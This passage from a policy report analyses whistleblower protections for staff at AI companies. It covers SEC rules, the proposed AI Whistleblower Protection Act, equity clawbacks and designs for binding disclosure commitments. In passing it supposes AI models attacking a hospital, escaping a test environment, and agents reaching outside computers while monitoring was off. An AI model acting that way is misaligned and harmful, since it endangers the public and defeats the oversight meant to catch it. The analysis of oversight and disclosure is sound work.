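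Most of these laws help people after they have spoken. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, which was at issue in the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements, applies even before anyone speaks. It forbids impeding a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Imposing an agreement that silences people in this way is a civil violation, even if the SEC finds no employee who kept quiet because of it.

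Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one with an $18 million penalty. That penalty would be small for a leading AI company, since it is 0.3% of what OpenAI was expected to spend on stock-based pay in 2025. But the rule also gives company lawyers a reason to correct their standard contracts before anyone complains, which helps everyone who signs the corrected versions.

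The rule protects reports to the SEC about securities but doesn't cover warnings to other agencies about dangerous models. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to write an AI version forbidding any agreement that staff could reasonably read as banning protected reports.

The SEC also pays rewards, usually 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties of over $1 million. Bullock and Arnold report that it has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. That is more than the $4.18 million in vested equity held by the hypothetical engineer in the earlier example of AI pay. But a few very large awards raise the average, and most people who send a tip get nothing.

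The reward scheme covers AI companies that mislead investors about their technology. A similar scheme for reporting dangers that break no law would need another source of money, because rewards normally come out of fines and nobody can fine a company for something legal.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025. Three Democrats and two other Republicans co-sponsored it. The sponsors said restrictive severance agreements and NDAs discourage staff from reporting to the federal government (Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act, Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

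The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, not only frontier developers. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "security vulnerability", which the bill defines as a lapse that could let someone steal the technology. They could also report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, which would include many dangers that break no law.

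The "substantial and specific" test comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have decades of practice applying it. Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. The evaluator's evidence about hospitals would probably pass the test, because it concerns one model, a known weakness and an identifiable group of victims. Coxon's warning that companies are racing towards superintelligence would probably fail. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

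Gitau and colleagues object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say are new to federal whistleblower law. They argue that staff would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. In the hospital case, managers responded by adding weak safeguards. A court would have to decide whether that response was "appropriate", which the bill does not define.

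The objection is sound but slightly overstated. The bill protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, so the evaluator would only have to show that it was reasonable to think the safeguards were inadequate. The wording might also encourage staff to give managers a chance to fix a problem first. But it would make lawyers less certain when advising a nervous client, and Congress could delete the wording and keep the danger test.

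Staff could report to a regulator, law enforcement, the US Attorney General or Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with authority to act. Companies could not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass them for reporting. An employee who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and after 180 days could seek a jury trial in federal court, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. As in California, the employee would have to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. Gitau and colleagues interpret the bill as usually allowing at least six years to bring a claim.

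The bill's remedies are reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. It includes no punitive damages, fines, or rewards.

It also provides that these rights "may not be waived or altered by any contract" and bars companies from forcing disputes over them into private arbitration. So an AI company could not use an agreement like the one Sarah Wynn-Williams signed with Meta to stop a protected report or keep a retaliation case out of court. The company could still use such an agreement against someone who criticised it in a book.

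The bill would leave some gaps even for employees. It covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would also have to show a substantial danger. Unlike California law, it does not expressly protect people who refuse an unlawful order. Luskin wants the bill to cover reports that a company has broken its own safety procedures, citing OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. This change would cover many real complaints, but it might lead companies to write looser procedures.

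### Recovering lost equity

Double back pay may be worth little to an AI researcher, because skilled researchers find new jobs quickly and courts subtract the new earnings. The hypothetical engineer loses about $1.39 million in unvested equity on dismissal. If the engineer finds an equally paid job after three months, the lost salary is about $70,000, and double back pay is about $139,000, a tenth of the lost equity.

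It is unclear whether the engineer could also recover the equity. Gitau and colleagues think that S.1792 as written would probably let people reclaim vested equity and count unvested equity towards double back pay, but they describe the case law as thin and contested. Courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost stock options and sometimes treated such losses as too speculative, particularly where the shares have no market price. In the recent case *Shah v. Skillz*, a court held that stock options are not "wages". A company's lawyers would cite that ruling, although it does not decide what "back pay" means in a federal bill.

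Gitau and colleagues would settle the question by adding "equity or equity-like compensation" to the back pay clause. The doubled award would then be about $2.9 million, before subtracting any equity from the new employer. An award that large would give a company a financial reason to hesitate before dismissing a critic.

Sayidali and colleagues propose a different sentence, which would expressly make clawing back equity a form of unlawful retaliation. Their sentence deals with what the company may do rather than what the employee can recover. It would have applied to OpenAI's threat to cancel Daniel Kokotajlo's units if he had made a protected report, but he wanted to criticise the company in public, which the bill would not protect.

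Neither proposal mentions exclusion from tender offers. The bill may already cover it, because it forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment (U.S. Congress, 2025). A former employee could argue that access to share sales is one of those terms, but wouldn't have to if the bill named tender offers.

### Outside testers and visa holders

Some of the people best placed to spot a dangerous model work outside the company that made it. If a METR researcher found that a company had misreported test results, S.1792 would probably not protect them against the company, because they work for METR. Unpaid testers are in a similar position. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a company can use its terms of service to end a tester's access after an inconvenient finding.

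Whistleblowers have lost cases because of this kind of gap before. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

Their fix would cover anyone who gets access to a company's non-public system under a written agreement with the company. That would include METR's staff and invited testers, but not an independent researcher who found the same flaw in a public chatbot.

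A dismissed worker on an H-1B, the most common visa for skilled staff, usually has no more than 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the US. Under S.1792, workers could not go to court until 180 days after complaining to the Department of Labor, so even a worker with a strong case might have to leave the country four months before they could sue.

Gitau and colleagues propose temporary permission to stay and work for up to two years, starting when a person files a credible complaint rather than when they win. Some people might file weak complaints to gain time, so the proposal's success would depend heavily on how carefully officials checked the evidence.

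### The federal bills in December 2026

As of June 2026, S.1792 had not advanced on its own since the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, according to Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*.

That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route, proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They credit the amendment with extending the protections to contractors, but S.1792 already covered them.

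The defence bill has separate House and Senate versions, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The full Senate had therefore not adopted the whistleblower amendment. Negotiators from the two chambers could still add it to the final text, but no public report from early December shows that they had agreed to do so, and the amendment was not law.

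A rival proposal could help some staff and hurt others. In June Representative Jay Obernolte, who also co-sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). One section would prohibit retaliation, and another would "federalize" state laws on developing AI models. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk resembles California's and uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. If the final law displaced SB 53 and used that definition for whistleblowers, staff outside California would gain protection, but the evaluator worried about hospitals might still lack it.

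Three newer proposals (the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act) would set up a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none would override stronger state laws, but does not discuss whether the bills protect whistleblowers. Such a law could help staff even without a whistleblower section. If a release breached a binding federal safety standard, staff who reported it would be reporting lawbreaking, which section 1102.5 already protects in California.

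Whistleblower protection has wide support but may not be anyone's first priority. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which endorsed S.1792 in 2025, joined other organisations in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). Their minimum demands for an AI law were binding standards, independent audits and room for stronger state laws. They listed whistleblower protection among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

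*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy said in September that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the November elections, and probably until the new Congress. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee, though his bill has had Democratic co-sponsors from the start.

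### From the regulator to the newspaper

Suppose the evaluator reports the hospital danger to a suitable regulator on 1 March and hears nothing. On 15 June the evaluator gives the test results to a newspaper, and the company fires the evaluator the next day. Whether the law protects the evaluator depends mostly on where they work.

| Law | Report to the regulator | Disclosure to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
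| California, section 1102.5 | Only if the evaluator reasonably believes the company broke a law, such as by ignoring its published framework | Not protected |
| California, SB 53 | Probably not protected, since one attack would fall below the threshold | Not protected |
| New York, section 740 | Protected, normally after trying to tell the company | Not protected |
| S.1792, if Congress passed it | Probably protected, but the company would argue that its safeguards were an appropriate response | Not protected |
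| UK, 1998 Act | Protected if the subject is within the regulator's remit | Possibly protected, if going public was reasonable |
| EU directive | Protected if the evaluator reasonably believes the release breached the AI Act | Probably protected, since more than three months had passed |

In the US, going to the newspaper would also weaken the protection for the earlier report. The company could say that it dismissed the evaluator for leaking confidential test results, which is lawful, and that it would have done so even without the report to the regulator. In California, the 90-day presumption would also have expired, because the leak came 106 days after the report. An evaluator who waited for the regulator would be worse off on this point than one who had gone to the press in April.

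The evaluator could strengthen their case by limiting what they gave the newspaper. Under the UK Act, a tribunal would consider whether the disclosure was reasonable. It might well accept a summary of the failed tests, but would be much less likely to accept disclosure of the wording that made the model attack a hospital.

Gitau and colleagues want Grassley's bill, S.1792, to protect disclosures to the public on terms close to the EU's, with an exception for classified information. Federal employees already have some protection of this kind, although Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in the US. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal fired for telling a reporter about a plan to take marshals off certain overnight flights. S.1792 takes its "substantial and specific danger" test from the law MacLean relied on, but it would not protect AI staff who take their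 evidence to a reporter.

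## Arguments for and against binding disclosure commitments

American law would rarely protect an AI employee who went to a reporter, but the company could promise to do so. Such a disclosure commitment is binding if someone can enforce it, so its value depends on who could sue if the company broke it and whether the company could withdraw it first. The White House accord reported in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) is not binding in this sense, because no one can sue to enforce a moral obligation.

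### Ways to bind a company

The easiest step for a company is to announce a policy. In California, even an announced policy can become a contract that staff accept by continuing to work, but the contract is weak. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other posts if their jobs were eliminated, and that this policy would last as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April, and some of the managers sued.

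The court ruled four to three for Pacific Bell, holding that an employer can end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, if it does not interfere with vested benefits. Pacific Bell did not have to show that its business plan had suffered. Courts in a few other states, including Arizona, require the employees' consent. The Arizona judges worried that an employer could otherwise change the terms and fire someone on the same day.

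An AI company in San Francisco that announced "we will never punish staff for safety disclosures" could probably cancel the promise later. A promise with a fixed term, such as ten years, should be harder to end early.

A term in every employment contract is stronger. Employees could sue for breach, and so could former employees if the contract said the term outlasts the job. The company could not remove the term from a signed contract without the employee's consent, but most American employers can dismiss staff at will, so it could offer a new contract without the term and dismiss anyone who refused. To prevent this, the original contract could treat such a dismissal as retaliation and keep protecting disclosures about anything the employee learned before the term was removed.

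An irrevocable waiver of non-disparagement rights mainly gives a former employee a defence to present to the judge or arbitrator if the company sues. The strength of that defence depends heavily on the waiver's wording. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes two versions that OpenAI sent to former staff in 2024. One said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", an intention that could change. The other said it was "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision", which is much harder to take back.

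Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received the second version. It did not release him from his promise to hide the agreement's existence, so he said nothing in public until the company gave him permission. A good waiver would also cover secrecy clauses and stop the company from asking for new restrictions. It would not help someone the company fired, or sued for revealing confidential information.

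A company could also promise in its equity plan not to cancel anyone's equity, force a sale or exclude a holder from a tender offer because of a protected disclosure. Equity holders, including former staff, could then sue if the company broke that promise. Companies usually keep the right to amend these plans, so the clause should require the holder's consent to any change affecting existing grants.

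The plan would also need a careful definition of "cause". Jacob Hilton, who signed the Right to Warn letter, wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's sign-on agreements had threatened the vested equity of people fired for cause, and that "cause" included breaching confidentiality. He credited OpenAI with retracting that clause. A plan that banned forfeiture for speech but kept that definition of cause would protect very few disclosures.

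The company could promise to vest an employee's whole equity grant if it dismisses them over a protected disclosure. The hypothetical engineer described earlier would then keep about $1.39 million. Gitau and colleagues suggest accelerated vesting as a legal remedy and compare its likely effect to that of the SEC's rewards.

Letting outsiders enforce the promise is harder. Under the California Supreme Court's *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* (2019), people who did not sign a contract can sue over it only if they would probably benefit from it and if benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the signatories. The lawsuit must also fit the contract's objectives and what the signatories reasonably expected, according to the law firm Constangy's *California Snapshot*. In that case, an employee tried to sue her employer's payroll company and lost, even though employees clearly benefit from a payroll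 contract.

A promise made "for the public good" would probably fail the same test if a member of the public sued. A stronger contract would name a particular non-profit, state that the non-profit may sue, and require its consent to any change. A dismissed employee might settle and go quiet, but the non-profit could still enforce the promise because it would not be part of the settlement. A company could instead make the promise to a public official, as OpenAI did with other safety promises in its 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General.

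Only a statutory duty would bind companies that would never volunteer. Staff could normally sue under it, and the law could also let a regulator act. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For OpenAI in 2025, the maximum would have been more than $120 million per violation, many times what any single employee is likely to win. But a law may come only after a scandal or crisis, whereas a company could change its contracts this month. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress passed the main whistleblower laws for finance only after the Enron scandal and the 2008 crash.

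| Form | Who could sue | Could the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced policy | Staff who worked under it, if a court treats it as a contract | Yes in California, after a reasonable time and with notice |
| Term in employment contracts | Current staff, and former staff if the term outlasts the job | Not alone, but it could make new terms a condition of keeping the job |
| Irrevocable waiver | Mainly a defence for people whom the company sues | Not if it is a properly drafted release |
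| Equity plan clause | Anyone holding equity | Not for existing grants, if the plan requires the holder's consent |
| Promise outsiders can enforce | The organisation or official it names | Not without that party's consent, if the contract says so |
| Statutory duty | Staff, and a regulator if the law allows | No, only legislators can repeal it |

### Four premises in favour

Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, urged AI companies to adopt the Right to Warn principles. The argument for making a commitment to them binding depends on four premises, some stronger than others.

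The first argument for binding commitments is that insiders hold information others lack, as *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues. Bullock and Arnold add that often only the people who helped build a model have the expertise to spot its dangers.

OpenAI's record in 2026 supports this. It disclosed the Hugging Face hack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, according to the commentary by Koch and two co-authors. However, the victim exposed the first incident and outside investigators found the second, so neither discovery is known to have needed a whistleblower. Outsiders depend most on staff to learn about problems such as a failed test before release, which, unlike an attack on another company, has no victim who may notice it. Audits and incident reports could supply some of the same information,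 but Bullock and Arnold note that the US has mostly not made them mandatory.

The second premise, that companies can reverse voluntary promises, is true. *Asmus* shows that the law often allows it, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing models it could not control. Hilton adds that the public has no good way to tell whether a company is keeping a voluntary commitment.

A promise that a company can withdraw still has some value, because withdrawing it openly would warn the staff. thezvi, who supports most of the letter, doubts that any promise not to retaliate is credible. Even a binding promise would barely help a critic whom managers quietly stop inviting to meetings, since the critic could seldom prove retaliation. It would help most with dismissals, lawsuits and lost equity, which leave records.

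Third, supporters argue that a threat can deter people even if no court would enforce it. Bullock and Arnold make this point about NDAs, and the interviews and complaint data described earlier give it some support. They also argue that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its terms left the company and its rivals legally free to propose similar terms.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, signed the exit agreement, but as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. It had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She still thought the agreement probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her word.

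Barnes named three larger obstacles to criticism: confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over researchers, and researchers' own wish to remain neutral experts. Her examples of informal power were that a company might become less keen to collaborate or might make life harder for a critic's colleagues. She is one person, and running an evaluator gives her unusual reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. But if she is typical, the third premise is true but less important than supporters think, because removing every non-disparagement clause would leave all three obstacles in place.

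The last premise is that a commitment is a small burden for a company that does not retaliate. Bullock and Arnold call whistleblower protection "minimally burdensome" because it does not delay products or require new safety procedures. They note that Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, both wary of heavy regulation, reacted favourably to whistleblower protection bills.

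Even a well-behaved company would sometimes have to defend itself against meritless claims. If a large developer faced ten a year and spent $300,000 on each, the total of $3 million would be about 0.05% of OpenAI's expected spending on stock-based pay in 2025. A single such claim would be a much heavier burden for a start-up with thirty employees. Bullock and Arnold were defending a bill that covers reports to managers and the government. A promise that covers disclosures to newspapers could cost far more, because publishing a secret can hurt a company that has done nothing wrong.

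The premises therefore strongly support protecting criticism and reports to officials, but give weaker support to protecting people who publish confidential material. Critics of binding commitments object most to this last protection.

### Secrets and false alarms

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, told the letter's signatories in June 2024 that he agreed with its spirit but thought the letter was a serious error. He wrote that disclosing confidential information from AI companies, "however well-intentioned, can be outright dangerous". Bullock and Arnold, who support legislation, partly agree, warning that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors.

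The usual reply to Achiam, that the letter's third principle excludes trade secrets, is incomplete because some dangerous details have no commercial value. For example, the exact wording that makes a model help with a cyberattack could help a criminal but would not help a rival copy the model. A good commitment would exclude details that could help someone cause harm as well as those that could help a competitor. The employee might still misjudge which details are dangerous, and nobody can recall a published document, which is a good reason to prefer a regulator or an expert body as the first recipient.

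Achiam's second complaint was that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. thezvi disagreed with that description but still thought the fourth principle, on publishing confidential information as a last resort, went too far. He thought an employee facing a true emergency should break the rules and accept the consequences.

Expecting leakers to accept the consequences does discourage frivolous leaks, but it selects people by wealth and courage more than by accuracy. An engineer who has sold $4 million of shares can risk those consequences even if the concern turns out to be wrong, while a recent recruit on a work visa may be unable to risk them even if the concern is right.

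Others, including Platformer, had complained that the warnings were thin. CASMI, a Northwestern University centre, found it "baffling" that the open letter's signatories had written about NDAs instead of real dangers, and wanted them to speak up at once (*the open letter a disappointing focus on legalities over critical issues*).

But a commitment that protected only general criticism would produce more of the vague warnings these critics dislike. CASMI was also asking people to take the risk that the letter was meant to remove.

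A threshold such as the "substantial and specific danger" test in Senator Grassley's bill can screen out much speculation. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment and reach another company's systems. That employee would have been predicting a specific event with a known mechanism. Even a sound warning may look false afterwards if it leads the company to fix the problem, so a commitment should require warnings to be judged by what the employee reasonably believed at the time.

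### Candour inside safety teams

Achiam also argued that product staff would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if those researchers might wreck a launch or criticise it later. He described an unwritten bargain in which company leaders let staff talk freely in public about AI's dangers as long as they didn't reveal confidential information.

Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that colleagues had invited her into launch discussions for her view of ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This answers part of Achiam's point by showing that colleagues may welcome objections raised in internal discussions, but Askell did not say that they would welcome someone who might take the argument to a newspaper.

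Achiam's account of the bargain is also open to doubt. He wrote it within weeks of Vox's report on OpenAI's exit agreements. Korbak and colleagues later warned of the opposite danger, that safety staff would stay silent out of fear, and called well-defined procedures for working with outsiders "an essential safety mechanism".

At the same company, a product manager may share less with someone who has an unlimited right to publish, and a researcher may say less to a manager who can fire them without giving written reasons. A precise disclosure commitment could reassure both, since the manager would know that an ordinary disagreement cannot end up in the press and the researcher would know what is safe to say. No published study measures how such commitments affect candour.

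### Grudges, rivals and paid silence

Someone who expects to lose their job for poor work might file a safety concern first, to make the dismissal look like retaliation. The promise to vest a whole equity grant would make this more tempting.

Companies can limit this by protecting employees only from punishment for the disclosure itself, so that a manager with dated records of an employee's poor work can still dismiss that employee. Testing the employee's motives would be worse, because a person with a grudge may be telling the truth, and people who get on well with their managers may have less reason to speak. Companies could instead examine what the employee disclosed. Saunders, for example, treats it as misuse when an employee uses a day set aside for open criticism to attack her manager over something unrelated to the systems she builds.

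A rival company could also encourage a damaging leak. A commitment could exclude anyone a rival pays for the disclosure, and trade secret law would still apply to the rival. Holding a rival's shares should not be enough to exclude someone. Otherwise, Jacob Coxon's OpenAI equity would have excluded him from protection when he criticised Anthropic.

Another objection is that banning payments for silence limits employees' freedom to accept them. A departing engineer who has nothing to say and would like $70,000 may lose that money under a ban. Meta relies on a similar idea when it says that Sarah Wynn-Williams signed her agreement voluntarily.

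thezvi's comments on Leopold Aschenbrenner show both sides of the argument. By his account, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner just before his first equity vested and offered it to him if he signed the exit papers. thezvi saw this as better than threatening equity that somebody already owns, because Aschenbrenner would have received something new in return. He still called it terrible public policy.

The freedom argument is weak for safety concerns because the bargain between the company and the employee puts other people at risk. It is weaker still when people sell their silence before they know what they will learn. The Google DeepMind staff whose frustration Wilkins describes did this when they took their jobs. Under a narrow ban, a company could still pay for a release of legal claims or for silence about office disputes. It might offer somewhat less, which would leave people with nothing to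 disclose worse off.

### Telling staff less

A company that cannot stop its staff from speaking out may share information with fewer of them, which could defeat the purpose of a disclosure commitment. This follows from Achiam's point about meetings.

A binding disclosure commitment could make disclosure less likely if the company responds by showing safety results to fewer people. Suppose 200 employees know about a failed safety test, and each has a 1% chance of disclosing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 87%. If a commitment doubles each person's chance to 2%, but the company shows the results to only 20 people, the chance of a disclosure falls to 33%. Staff would also be less able to fix the problem, because fewer of them would know about it.

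One objection to binding disclosure commitments is that they could lead a company to restrict which staff see its test results. That secrecy would hurt the company, because researchers cannot fix flaws they don't know about, and good researchers may leave. Companies also already have reasons to restrict information, since departing staff take what they know to competitors. A cautious drafter would still take the risk seriously and add a promise that named safety staff will always see test results. Protecting reports to regulators, while allowing disclosure to the press only in limited circumstances, would also give a company less reason to restrict access.

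### Narrower designs

Achiam proposed the simplest compromise, writing that a policy on "discussions of risk without confidential material would have been perfectly sufficient". Such a policy would protect nearly all of what Coxon published without exposing secrets. But it would not protect someone who disclosed confidential details of a particular failed test.

Another option is to protect confidential reports only when they are made to managers or the government. Grassley's bill sets this limit, which Bullock and Arnold think is sensible, though they write that it excludes the media "for better or worse." This approach works only if some official has the expertise and power to act on the reports.

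thezvi separates the possible punishments instead of the kinds of speech. He thinks it highly reasonable to ask that companies not sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm, even if they may still fire them. An employee would then risk a job but not bankruptcy. A company could easily extend this to vested equity.

Staged disclosure allows an employee to go public only after other routes have failed, with exceptions for emergencies. Gitau and colleagues would protect a public disclosure in any of these circumstances:

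- The employee has already reported the problem inside or outside the company, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
- The employee reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- The employee reasonably believes that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Some supporters present binding disclosure commitments as an alternative to heavier regulation, because a company could develop its products freely while its staff could still alert the public.

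The third condition could make the others irrelevant. After the OpenAI dismissals of 2026, a nervous researcher might reasonably expect retaliation for almost any report and go straight to a newspaper. An anonymous channel run by an outsider would make that expectation less reasonable, so a company that wanted staff to use the earlier stages would have a reason to build a good one.

The commitment also needs to state how many days count as a "reasonable time." Saunders imagines a company that must reply within 30 days, after which the employee may speak to a reporter while keeping confidential details to a minimum. A company could release a model well before the 30 days are up, so the exception for imminent danger has to cover that case.

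Saunders also suggests an intermediate stage. An independent organisation that received confidential reports could announce that it had heard several concerns about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. The public would get a warning from a body with a reputation to protect, and the details would stay confidential.

### Two invented disclosures

Ruth tests AI agents at a company that has told its customers it monitors every agent during testing. She discovers that managers switched off the monitoring for a third of the agents to save money, and that some of those agents had tried to reach outside computers. On 1 March she reports this to a regulator and through the company's anonymous channel, which promises a reply within 30 days. On 5 April, having heard nothing, she tells a newspaper what happened and that the company has known since 1 March. She gives the reporter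 no code, no colleagues' names and no account of how the monitoring works.

Owen, an engineer at the same company, has just missed a promotion and accepted a job at a rival. He posts a 40-page internal document online and writes that the company is reckless and its next model could end civilisation. The document explains how the company trains its models and lists prompts that get around their safeguards. He hadn't raised any concerns with anyone before posting it, and nothing in the document supports his prediction.

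| Design | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism only | Not protected, because her facts are confidential | Protected for calling the company reckless, but not for the document |
| Reports to managers and officials | Protected for both reports, but not for the newspaper | Not protected |
| No lawsuits or blacklisting, but dismissal allowed | She could lose her job, but the company could not sue her | The same, unless the design excludes trade secrets and dangerous details |
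| Staged disclosure | Protected | Not protected for the document |

Only staged disclosure protects what Ruth told the newspaper without also protecting Owen's publication of the document. It should be combined with a rule that protects plain criticism, so that the company could dismiss Owen for publishing the document but not for using the word "reckless".

The legal form of the commitment would decide what Ruth could do if the company fired her on 6 April. If her employment contract included a staged disclosure term, she could sue for lost pay. A matching clause in the equity plan would let her keep her vested shares, and perhaps the unvested ones. A waiver of the company's non-disparagement rights would not be enough by itself, because the company would accuse her of revealing confidential facts. If the company had only announced a policy, its lawyers might argue that it had already withdrawn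 the promise.

Ruth could also be wrong. A second system she had never heard of may have been monitoring the same agents. A commitment based on reasonable belief would still protect her, and the company would suffer some undeserved bad publicity. It could correct the story by publishing the second system's records, and it had already had 35 days to tell her the system existed.
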